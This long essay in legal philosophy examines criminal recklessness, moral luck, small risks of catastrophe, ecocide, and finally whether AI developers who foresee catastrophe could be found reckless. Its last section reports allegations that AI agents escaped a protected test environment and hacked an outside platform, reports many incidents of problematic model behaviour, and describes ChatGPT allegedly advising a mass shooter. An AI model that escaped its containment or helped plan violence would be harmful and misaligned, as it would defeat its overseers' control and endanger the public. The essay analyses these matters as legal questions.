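Hansson's current entry adds a different objection. He argues that outcomes, even if they include people's mental states, leave out the moral significance of taking a risk, because that is not a property of any single outcome. Suppose Ben tips his rubble and the alley happens to be empty, while another builder locks the gates at both ends before tipping his. The ordinary calculation rates Ben's act lower, since only his could have killed someone, but it gives no weight to any wrong he did to people who used the alley that evening and got home safely.

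A deontologist, someone who thinks that acts can be wrong whatever their results, might say that Ben violated those people's rights by endangering them. To include this, we would have to describe the outcome as "nobody was hurt, but Ben took a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone". The value of that outcome depends on how likely a different outcome was, but expected utility theory requires the value of each outcome to be independent of the probabilities. Another problem is that the calculation was supposed to tell us how wrong it is to take that chance, but we would have to know that already to put a number on the outcome.

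This is the factor Hansson needed, one that appears only when there is risk. How much it proves depends on whether endangering people wrongs them even if they are never harmed or frightened. Endangerment offences are only weak evidence that it does, because a legislature that cared only about preventing injuries would also have reason to punish dangerous conduct before it injures anyone.

### Awareness as a forecast

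Someone who judges only by results could also treat awareness as a sign of future results. Suppose that people who are aware of the risk, like Ben, create the same danger ten more times, and inattentive people, like Cora, five more times. We would then expect 0.10 further deaths from someone like Ben and 0.05 from someone like Cora. The grades of fault would follow expected harm once we looked beyond a single evening. Together with the economists' view of blame as a deterrent, this gives legislators a reason to punish recklessness more than negligence.

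To test whether it also explains blame, suppose Ben and Cora die of natural causes the next morning, and their diaries are found years later. Ben wrote that he had thought about the people in the alley and couldn't be bothered with the stairs. Cora wrote only that she was glad to be rid of the rubble. Neither can endanger anyone again or respond to a penalty, but most readers would still think worse of Ben.

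The reply that such reactions are useful habits does not show that they are correct. Yaffe's theory gives a reason to think they are correct, but someone who judges only by results can't use it. Yaffe treats Ben's awareness as evidence that he lacked concern for others when he tipped the rubble, which is true whatever happened afterwards.

### Longer sentences for worse luck

The argument so far relies on legal distinctions between states of mind. But the same law lets a court imprison Ben for ten years if someone dies and for only one year if nobody is hurt. If legal distinctions are evidence of what people deserve, this one suggests that people deserve more punishment when they are unlucky.

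That would not justify judging risk by outcomes alone, since results can matter without being all that matters. But anyone who accepts how the law treats states of mind but not how it treats luck should be able to explain why.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in his essay *Moral Luck*. In one of his examples, a person remembers leaving a baby in a running bath and races upstairs. The person has done something awful if the baby has drowned, but has merely been careless if it hasn't. Yet we also believe that people are to blame only for what they can control, and the difference between the two cases is luck. Nagel thought we hold both beliefs too deeply to simply drop one.

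Michael Moore has doubts about punishing negligence, but he firmly argues that results affect how much blame a person deserves. He says that people who have killed someone feel far guiltier than people who nearly did, and he takes this feeling as evidence that they are guiltier. He also points out that luck affects the temptations people meet and the character they develop, so if luck always cancelled blame, hardly anyone would deserve blame for anything.

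Larry Alexander, Ferzan's co-author, can answer that people make their own choices even if luck determines which choices they face. On this view, someone who never faced a temptation has made no bad choice to be blamed for, whereas Ben made the same bad choice whether or not anyone died.

In *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007), David Enoch and Andrei Marmor also reject moral luck. They argue that we can explain our different reactions without supposing that the unlucky person is more to blame. A driver who has killed a child may owe the family an apology and compensation, and there would be something wrong with a driver who felt nothing. These are real moral differences between that driver and an equally careless one who hit nobody, but they don't require a difference in blame.

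The philosopher David Lewis defended the law without assuming that luck affects blame. He imagined a court that sentences everyone who attempts murder to a lottery, in which losers are punished severely and winners mildly. They all receive the same sentence because they face the same risk. Lewis suggested that present law is a disguised lottery of this kind, in which the crime itself serves as the draw.

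Under the Code's maximums, Ben would face a 1% chance of ten years and a 99% chance of one year. His expected maximum is 1.09 years, whatever happens that evening. Lewis thought such a lottery was not obviously unjust, though he did not claim to have shown that it is just.

Simons does not take a side on whether luck can increase blame. He insists only that luck cannot create blame without some fault in what the person did, judged by what was foreseeable at the time. Criminal law mostly follows this rule, so Dev commits no crime even if his rubble kills someone.

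### How people judge the unlucky

Psychologists have found that whether ordinary people blame an unlucky person more than a lucky one depends on whether they can compare the two. Philosophers have often assumed that people do blame the unlucky person more.

Kneer and Machery used a story much like Nagel's in *No luck for moral luck*. A mother is filling a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stay beside it, and leaves for five minutes to answer the phone. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other the mother, Beth, returns to find him where she left him. In the first study, 196 people each read one version. Those who read about Anna judged the mother's conduct more wrong and less permissible than those who read about Beth did, and thought she deserved more blame and punishment.

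In a second study, 95 people read both versions and rated both mothers. In the experiments where people could compare the two cases, the vast majority judged the lucky and the unlucky person equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. Kneer and Machery report that about two-thirds of participants in earlier comparisons had also judged the two alike. When researchers asked directly whether luck should make a difference, between 63% and 90% said no.

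In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń looked for the cause in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides there will be no flood this year and spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

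People who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely. They also agreed more strongly that Ms Russel should have been aware of a substantial risk, and they blamed her more. The outcome had no statistically significant effect of its own on blame once the analysis controlled for how well founded they thought her belief was and how negligent they thought she was. But judgments about probability and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on how much punishment they thought she deserved.

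These results suggest that hindsight bias causes much of the extra blame. A 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found that judges show this bias too when they assess negligence. A harmful result may therefore lead a court to judge someone negligent when it would otherwise have thought their conduct reasonable.

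However, changing one's mind about a risk after an accident isn't always a bias, and Nobes (2023) considers whether people are partly revising their judgments rationally. Suppose we think a driver was equally likely to have been taking a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing someone. If the driver then kills someone, we should be about 99% sure that the risk was the larger one. But if we already know the risk, as we do in Ben's case, we learn nothing new about it from the death.

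Kneer and Skoczeń tried several ways of reducing the effect. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the result helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine other results. The most effective method was to have an expert say how likely the harm had been, probably because it left little room for guessing.

Hindsight doesn't fully account for punishment. In one study in *They should have known better*, 341 people judged a driver. The outcome had a fairly slight effect on blame, but most participants chose a heavy punishment when, and only when, the driver had been negligent and the result was bad. Nobes found the same pattern, which resembles the Code's rule for negligent homicide in requiring both a faulty act and a bad result, in that case a death. Legislators set the penalties for manslaughter and endangerment in advance, without judging a particular accident, so hindsight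 bias is unlikely to be the main reason the penalties differ.

These experiments give us some reason to trust the law's distinctions between states of mind more than its distinctions based on luck. When people see the lucky and unlucky cases together, most no longer blame the unlucky person more. But in Robinson and Darley's studies, people who saw every version of a story still assigned more punishment for each more serious grade of fault. The comparison is imperfect because Robinson and Darley asked about punishment, which depends on results more than blame does. It also doesn't prove that the grades are morally correct, since people can be mistaken even after careful comparison.

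### How much of the argument survives

The argument succeeds against the view that actual results alone, or expected results alone, determine how much blame a risk-taker deserves, even if Moore is right that causing harm adds to blame. One real difference between equally dangerous acts is enough, so we need not accept all four of the Code's grades. The best example is the difference between Ada and Ben, because they held the same beliefs about the danger. Cora is a weaker example because choice theorists and their critics disagree about whether she deserves any blame.

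The argument does not show that people should ever choose an act with worse expected results. A company could compare the expected harm of two designs and choose the safer one, and we might still need to know what its managers believed and wanted before deciding how much to blame them.

A consequentialist can consistently hold that deterrence and future danger are the only reasons to blame Ada more than Ben. But they must then accept that, if both had died the next morning, Ada would have been no more to blame than Ben, even though she hoped to crush a man and he wanted to avoid the stairs.

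## Small chances of very large harm

Ben was reckless only if we assume a jury would call a 1-in-100 chance of killing someone substantial, and that assumption is harder to make for smaller chances. If the risk had instead been a 1-in-a-million chance that his rubble would break a gas main and flatten the district, a lawyer could not say with confidence whether he had committed a crime.

### Two readings of "substantial"

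If "substantial" means a fixed minimum probability, courts need a figure, such as the 5% Simons uses as an illustration. The term could instead mean a sliding scale, where a lower probability is enough if the harm is graver or the reason for taking the risk is weaker. A 1% risk of death might then be enough, while a lesser injury might require a 10% risk.

The Code's official commentary gives some support to both. It repeatedly treats awareness of a substantial risk as a separate requirement, but a footnote says that "less substantial risks might suffice" if the person has no pretence of a justification. Simons, who like Alexander and Ferzan would drop the threshold, suggests deleting the word "substantial", so that a jury would decide only whether the known risk was unjustifiable and how badly the person had behaved.

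On the last day of the 1997 ski season at Vail, Colorado, a lift operator and former ski racer named Nathan Hall skied straight down a steep, bumpy run with his weight back and his ski tips in the air. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. His ski hit Allen Cobb below the ear and killed him. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain. A judge upheld the dismissal of the manslaughter charge, reasoning that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not.

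In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected that test and sent the case to trial. It held that a court must weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its size. A person who points a revolver with one bullet in it at someone's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk, even though the chance of death is at most one in six.

The justices also warned against describing the conduct too generally. Driving a truck carries little risk of death, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway carries much more. "Skiing too fast for the conditions" seldom kills anyone, but Hall was skiing out of control at racing speed, uphill from other skiers. A court's estimate of the probability of death therefore depends partly on which details it includes.

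The jury convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide, and the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing* reports a sentence of 90 days in jail. Negligent homicide also requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so the jurors must have thought the danger was great enough. Presumably they were not sure that Hall had noticed it.

### Higher odds for murder

In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered a killing during a game called "Russian poker". James Malone, aged 17, loaded one cartridge into a revolver, held it against the side of a 13-year-old friend and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull killed the boy. The court put the danger at "at least sixty per cent". That is correct if the bullet was equally likely to be in any of five chambers and nobody spun the cylinder between pulls. With a spin before each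 pull, the danger would have been 49%.

Malone said he had put the cartridge where he did not expect it to fire, so he may have thought the risk was close to zero. The court accepted that he had not meant to kill his friend, but upheld his conviction for second-degree murder because he had done something dangerous and "uncalled-for" in callous disregard of the likely result.

Pennsylvania still counts an unintended killing as murder only if there was a high probability of death or serious injury. Writing for the same court in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Kevin R. Peters*, Dougherty (2026) upheld the murder convictions of a drunk driver who was going about 113 miles per hour while he felt for his phone on the floor. The driver had consciously disregarded an "extremely high risk", which Dougherty explained as one that makes death or serious injury "very likely". Under that wording, a person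 who knowingly took a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster and killed a million people could not be guilty of murder unless they intended to kill.

### Risks that cost little to remove

Tort courts have looked more closely at very small risks. On 9 August 1947, a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone as she stood outside her house near Manchester. It had travelled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Balls had left the ground about six times in roughly thirty years. If one in a hundred such balls hit somebody, there would be one injury every 500 years on average.

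Miss Stone lost in the House of Lords in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). Lord Porter said that a remote possibility of injury is not enough for negligence, because otherwise nobody could safely drive a car or fly an aeroplane. The injury must have been probable enough that a reasonable person could anticipate it. Lord Reid agreed that the risk was too remote, as The Daily Star's *Cricket in the Dock* recounts, but thought that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

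Fifteen years later, in the 1966 appeal *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty*, usually called *The Wagon Mound No. 2*, Lord Reid explained when a small risk does matter. A ship had spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire damaged other ships. The chance of a fire had been low because such oil is hard to ignite on water, but the judges held the ship's operators liable.

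Lord Reid said a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only for a "valid reason", such as the considerable expense of removing it. The operators had no such reason, since discharging the oil was an offence and lost them money, and a watchful engineer could have stopped it early. A reasonable person therefore would not ignore even a small risk when removing it costs little. Lord Reid made an exception for dangers that a reasonable person would brush aside as "far-fetched".

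This rule is close to the Hand formula with a burden of precaution of almost nothing. It is a rule about negligence, and the engineer apparently never thought about fire. Someone who does think about fire and lets the oil run anyway has no justification. Under the Code's commentary, a less substantial risk would then be enough for recklessness.

### A revolver, a fast car and a parcel

Three people each risk other people's lives. One points a revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers at a stranger and pulls the trigger. Another drives too fast across town, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing somebody. The third sends a virus sample by ordinary post, with a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting an outbreak that kills a million people.

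| | Expected deaths | Fixed minimum of 1% | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver | 0.17 | Substantial | Substantial |
| Fast car | 0.0001 | Not substantial | Substantial only if the reason is very weak |
| Parcel | 10 | Not substantial | Substantial unless the reason is very strong |

The parcel's expected harm is 60 times the revolver's and 100,000 times the car's. Under a fixed minimum probability, the parcel is still no more reckless than the car, and raising the minimum to 5% or lowering it to 0.1% would not change any result in the table. On the sliding scale, the sender of the parcel needs an excellent reason for using the post. The sender does not have one if a secure courier would have cost $500, because the expected cost of using the post is $100 million when a life is valued at $10 million.

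People can stay below a fixed minimum level of risk by dividing up their risks, like the contractor who decides about guard rails one site at a time. If each of a hundred parcels has an independent 0.9% chance of killing somebody, together they have a 60% chance of causing at least one death.

Even an extremely low minimum probability can allow great expected harm. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped work on the first atomic bomb if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been above about three in a million. (Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, denied that there had ever been such a chance.) About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million comes to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

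The sliding scale has the opposite weakness, because without a lower limit it would let a prosecutor call almost any research reckless. A 1-in-10-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 0.8 expected deaths, almost five times as many as the revolver. Anyone can imagine a way for an ordinary experiment to end the world, and nobody can show that its probability is one in a trillion rather than one in ten billion. Lord Reid's exception for far-fetched dangers is a better limit than a number, because a court applying it looks at the evidence that the danger is real.

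The sliding scale is the better reading, but courts have not tested it on harm of this size. In *Hall*, the justices contrasted a small chance of death with a large chance of a very minor injury. They did not compare one death with a million, and a jury might not treat a million deaths as a million times as serious.

### When nobody knows the odds

A revolver has a known number of chambers, and the cricket club had decades of experience. There is no such record for a technology that could cause a disaster but never has. People may still estimate the probability, as some leaders of AI companies do, but nobody can check their estimates against past cases.

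Uncertainty about a probability does not make it low. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000. Her overall estimate should be the average, about 1 in 99. If she goes ahead because the chance "may be only 1 in 5,000", she is ignoring the equally likely possibility that it is 1 in 50.

The same arithmetic applies to reassuring calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety argument may itself be wrong:

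P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such reports contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. A manager who knows how often such reports contain serious mistakes cannot honestly claim to have relied on one in a billion.

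A person can be reckless without having estimated the probability of harm. The Colorado Supreme Court allows jurors to infer that a person was aware of a risk from his training and experience, or from what a reasonable person with that background would have understood. But they may not convict him of recklessness if he did not actually see the danger. In Simons's example, a speeding driver says that he can probably avoid a pedestrian but that "it's worth the risk" anyway. A jury could easily find that he was aware of a substantial risk. His belief that the risk was worth taking would not help him, because the Code's commentary indicates that a person need not realise that the risk is unjustifiable.

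It is harder to judge someone who knows that a disaster is possible but has no idea how likely it is. If recklessness requires awareness of at least a 5% chance, this person apparently isn't reckless. English law after *R v G* is easier to apply here, since it requires only awareness of a risk that it is unreasonable to take. Simons's deletion would bring the Code closer to it. But not knowing the odds cannot be enough for blame, or trying any new medicine would be blameworthy. Blame also depends on whether the person could have found out more, what precautions were available and how good the reason was for going ahead. If Hana had known only that boilers sometimes leak, she would still have had no good reason to refuse a $100 test.

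Courts disagree about people who see a danger but badly underestimate it. Simons describes a New York man who believed he could stop someone's heartbeat and then stab him harmlessly. He drove three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest and killed him. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider negligent homicide, since the defendant might not have perceived the risk. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after a contest over whether one person could open a knife faster than another could draw a loaded gun. The Texas court seems to have thought it irrelevant whether the person with the gun considered the danger minimal.

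Like *dolus eventualis*, the New York approach favours optimists. This is fair to someone who has studied the evidence and made a mistake, but too generous to someone whose confidence has no basis, especially if being wrong would kill a great many people.

### Announcing which risks are forbidden

Other people can learn very little from a verdict of "not reckless", because the risk may have been acceptable, the defendant may not have noticed it, or the lapse may not have been bad enough to count as gross. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, objects that American codes leave people to work out the permitted risks from such verdicts. He thinks a code should first state which risks it prohibits, in terms ordinary people can use, and only then explain how courts should judge those who create them.

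Robinson illustrates the difference with a sign outside a school that limits drivers to 30 miles per hour when children are outside and 50 when they are not. A man drives past at 50, wrongly believing that children are outside. Under the Code he is guilty of reckless endangerment, although he kept to the limit that applied. Robinson would convict him of an attempt at most. If children had been outside and the man had carelessly failed to notice them, he would have created a forbidden risk, but the Code would not punish him unless he hit someone. Robinson suggests making this a minor offence.

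Robinson's own definition of a prohibited risk is much less exact than the road sign. It covers any risk so likely and so harmful that a reasonable person would not think it justified in the circumstances. Someone about to post a virus could read it and not know whether a 1 in 100,000 chance was too high. He concedes that a code can do little more than name the relevant factors. He would also exempt risks that are common and generally considered lawful by the public, but no such established practice exists for a new technology.

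Regulators can be more precise. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills fifty or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. This sets a number for one point on the sliding scale, and a company can know it before building a plant, but it works only where somebody can estimate the frequency.

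The Code has an offence of risking a catastrophe, for people who recklessly create such a risk with fire, explosives, poison gas or similar means. Robinson notes that the offence is only a misdemeanour if the catastrophe does not occur. The ordinary maximum is one year in prison, the same as for endangering a single person.

### Postericide and ecocide

Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist, thinks international law needs a much graver offence. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), she proposes a crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to" bring about the extinction or near extinction of humanity. Her main concern is climate change. A person could be guilty of postericide even if no extinction followed. The definition has to allow this because no court would be left to try the crime after an extinction.

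The proposal fills a gap, because genocide requires an intention to destroy a particular group, and someone who risks everyone's life for profit has no such intention. But "fit to" does not specify how likely extinction must be. If one official's decision raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, the expected loss among people alive today is 800 lives, yet it would be strange to call the decision fit to end humanity. If a much higher chance is required, the crime may not cover most of the people McKinnon is worried about, because a danger such as climate change comes from many decisions that each contribute a little. If any contribution is enough, millions of people could be guilty, and none of them could know beforehand where the line was. Postericide remains an academic proposal, and no international court can prosecute it.

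Ecocide has come closer to becoming law. In 2021, a panel of twelve lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, drafted a definition for the International Criminal Court. It covers unlawful or wanton acts by people who know there is a "substantial likelihood of severe and either widespread or long-term damage" to the environment, even if the damage never occurs. The panel deliberately chose a lower standard than the Court's usual rule, which requires a person to intend a result or to be aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

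The panel defined "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A prosecutor relying on wantonness would therefore have to prove both that the person knew the damage was substantially likely and that it would be clearly excessive. A low probability of damage would not be enough, however small the benefits, unless judges read "substantial likelihood" itself as a sliding scale. A company that knowingly took a 1-in-100,000 chance of poisoning an ocean would probably escape conviction.

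Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, objected in 2021 that weighing damage against human benefits makes the crime human-centred, although its purpose is to protect nature for its own sake. Under this test, a profitable enough project could destroy a forest without being wanton. The panel answered that housing, transport and other useful developments can do severe damage, and that a definition without any weighing could make them criminal. Both points have merit, but the definition does not specify whose benefits count, so a government could cite the gains to its own citizens while people in another country lost their fishery.

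In September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Court's statute, but the member states have not adopted the proposal. Adoption would need a two-thirds majority, and the new crime would generally apply only to states that accepted the amendment. Belgium's parliament passed a criminal code in 2024 that includes a narrower version of ecocide.

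## Whether AI developers who foresee catastrophe are reckless

Some leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, while their companies continue to build it. To convict such a company of recklessness under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company was aware its own conduct created a substantial risk, that it had no adequate reason for taking that risk, and that doing so grossly deviated from how a law-abiding person would act in its situation.

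### What company leaders have said

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued five developers, using the developers' own words as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* includes these statements:

| Speaker | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | 2014 and 2023 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon", and AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" |
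| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI that matches people at most mental tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | The chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" is about 25% |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident |

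Courts can generally use a company's own statements against it, but these statements differ a good deal as evidence. Altman's remark, taken literally, means that the end of the world is more likely than not. He was speaking about AI in general, in the year OpenAI was founded. He added that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, and a jury might take the remark as a dark joke.

Only Amodei gave a figure, a 25% chance that things go really badly. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that he also gave a 3 in 4 chance that things go well. He was talking about the future of AI as a whole, and that could go really badly without mass death. The nonprofits add that the threat he described includes a large-scale biological attack, but the article they cite for this dates from July 2023, two years before the one they cite for the 25%.

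Anthropic's statement comes from an amended registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The nonprofits quote its reference to "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", but the comparison with the whole insurance industry is their paraphrase. Companies have to warn investors about serious risks in these filings, and they tend to include remote ones because investors can sue over a risk they left out. The passage is good evidence that Anthropic knew how large the harm could be, but it doesn't show how likely Anthropic thought that harm was.

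Developers received more specific warnings in 2026. According to the nonprofits, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked an outside platform, and OpenAI discovered this only days later. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. The incidents varied in severity, and most of those investigated by late September were not known to have caused real-world harm.

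A California murder case shows how earlier incidents can prove awareness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, describes Marjorie Knoller, who kept two very large dogs in an apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about thirty times, and Knoller had been warned repeatedly to train and muzzle them, before they killed a neighbour. She had admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them. A developer whose models keep escaping can hardly deny having considered that they might. But Knoller's dogs had already bitten a neighbour, while most of the AI incidents were intrusions into computer systems. Those incidents are strong evidence that developers knew they could lose control of a model, but weaker evidence that they expected anyone to die.

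Using public warnings as proof of guilt also gives executives a reason to stop making them. An AI company could tell its staff never to write down a probability of catastrophe, much as General Motors discouraged its staff from using the word "defect". To avoid rewarding silence, a court would have to rely more on test results and incident reports than on interviews.

### The risk from AI and the risk from one company

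Recklessness concerns the risk that the defendant's own conduct creates. Someone can believe that AI will probably go badly and also believe that their own company makes this no more likely. Suppose three chief executives all think there is a 25% chance of catastrophe if every company carries on as now, but disagree about what would happen if their own company stopped:

| What the executive believes about her company | Chance of catastrophe if it stops | What the company adds |
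|---|---|---|
| It speeds up the whole industry slightly | 24.9% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Rivals would do the same work anyway | 25% | Nothing |
| It is more careful than its rivals and influences them | 26% | Minus 1 percentage point |

If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the first executive believes that her company adds 1,000 expected deaths. If she also thinks that ten planned models contribute equally, then by her estimate each one adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, or 100 expected deaths. The third executive believes that her company prevents 10,000 expected deaths. A prosecutor who could prove only that an executive believed in the 25% could not show what effect she thought her own company had on the risk.

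Amodei's estimate is therefore much weaker evidence than it first seems. A report that quantified a particular model's risks before its release would be better evidence. The second and third beliefs are also very convenient for the people who hold them, so a jury could reasonably ask what evidence supports those beliefs. Under the choice theorists' view, a sincere belief would excuse the executive, however little she had done to check it.

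Another problem with the second belief is that it can leave nobody responsible for the 25%. If five companies would each do the work that any of the others left undone, none of them adds to the risk. Courts in tort cases generally reject this reasoning. When two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. The same approach would make each developer answer for the danger its own models create, even if a rival's models would have created it instead.

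### Reasons for going ahead

A developer's best justification is that AI could save many lives. Suppose releasing a model a year early would lead to medical advances that save a million people, but would also add a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected loss is 800,000 lives, so on expected lives alone the developer should release the model. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is eight million lives and the developer should wait. The answer depends on a probability that nobody can check against past cases.

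Developers also argue that they can't learn to make AI safe without releasing it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Altman saying in 2025 that companies learn by deploying systems step by step "while the stakes are relatively low". This is a sensible argument for releasing weak models early, since the company can learn from mistakes that do little harm. It weakens as models become more capable, because the stakes are no longer low.

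AI developers may argue that if they stopped, their rivals would carry on. The fact that somebody else would have done the same thing is generally no defence. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by showing that the client would have hired someone else. But a surgeon who takes on a dangerous operation can point out that the only other surgeon available has twice her death rate, because her decision to operate makes the patient safer. A developer can make the surgeon's argument only if it reduces the danger by taking the place of a less careful company, so being no worse than its rivals isn't enough.

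Five companies cannot all be more careful than their average. Each also puts pressure on the others, and a company that takes credit for its good influence should count that pressure too. Suppose one developer skips a month of testing, which adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, and its four rivals each respond by skipping a month, with the same effect. The first developer's decision has then added about 5 in 100,000. According to Florida's complaint, former employees warned in an open letter that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

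The Code's choice-of-evils defence may not help either. Dev could lose it if he overloaded the roof himself, and developers could lose it if they recklessly started a race. A jury would still have to decide whether the risk was unjustifiable.

Companies can answer that they have no lawful way to end the race by themselves. Some of their leaders have called for slower development. But Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down. If courts forbid such agreements, companies can slow down together only when a government requires it. This is a good reply to the charge that they kept competing, but it does little to excuse a company that skipped an easy precaution.

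The people whom AI developers put at risk have not agreed to it. A catastrophe would kill people who have never used a chatbot as well as the developers' shareholders. A developer could reply that nearly everyone would benefit from new medicines, much as most people endangered by traffic also use the roads. But road users accept small risks under rules their governments made, while a developer sets most of its own rules and decides for itself whether the danger is small.

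The decision to build the model at all is harder to condemn than the omission of a particular precaution, because so much may be gained from building it. Even if the benefits justify a release, they don't justify skipping a $2 million test that would make the release much safer, since the test would only delay the benefits a little. Florida, for example, alleges that Altman personally pushed out ChatGPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, without enough safety review, and that the company ignored precautions its own scientists had called for.

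### When every company does the same

A developer that runs the same tests as its rivals will argue that it can't have deviated grossly from the accepted standard. Judge Learned Hand answered this argument for tort law in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Hardly any tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind what is reasonable, and that courts have the final say.

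His rule concerns negligence. For recklessness, the Code compares the defendant with a law-abiding person, and a jury may doubt that everyone in a field full of well-qualified people is behaving outrageously. A comparison with other industries would help the prosecution. The nonprofits write that "no other industry" may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable, and a court could follow that reasoning by comparing AI companies with drug makers or airlines. A drug company that told investors its product might do uninsurable harm would still have to satisfy a regulator before selling it.

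A company's own promises are another possible standard. If a developer published a policy of not releasing any model that failed a certain test, and then released one, arguing that its rivals were no more careful would be a weak defence. The developer had already decided how much care the danger required, and knew it was taking less.

### Harm that passes through users

When AI agents escape during a company's own test, no outsider's decision comes between the company and the damage. Models on sale mostly do harm through something a user asks for, and the user may be a criminal.

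In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI after prosecutors read the chat logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT advised the gunman on ammunition and on when and where he would find the most people (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the one who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and denied any responsibility (Fortune, 2026). The company told WPTV that it identified the account after learning of the shooting and passed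 the information to the police.

ChatGPT isn't a person, so prosecutors must show that a human or a company meant to help with the crime. Knowing that some customers are criminals is rarely enough. Just Security compares two American prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a website full of prostitution ads, rewrote the ads to hide what they were selling and coached the people who placed them. Three of its officers were convicted at trial and two more pleaded guilty. FedEx carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. OpenAI offers one general service to hundreds of millions of people, so it looks much more like FedEx on the facts made public.

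Prosecutors could instead accuse a company of causing deaths through recklessness or gross negligence. They would not have to prove that it wanted to help the killer. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted both parents of a school shooter of involuntary manslaughter, after hearing that they had bought him a gun and ignored signs of his distress. Those parents knew about one particular boy, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users knows only as a matter of statistics that some of them are planning violence. The case against the company would be much stronger if its staff had seen this man's conversations before the shooting and done nothing.

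The person closest to the harm also tends to be blamed for it. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but found no basis for charging the car company. OpenAI relies on a similar idea in three civil suits over the Florida shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all.

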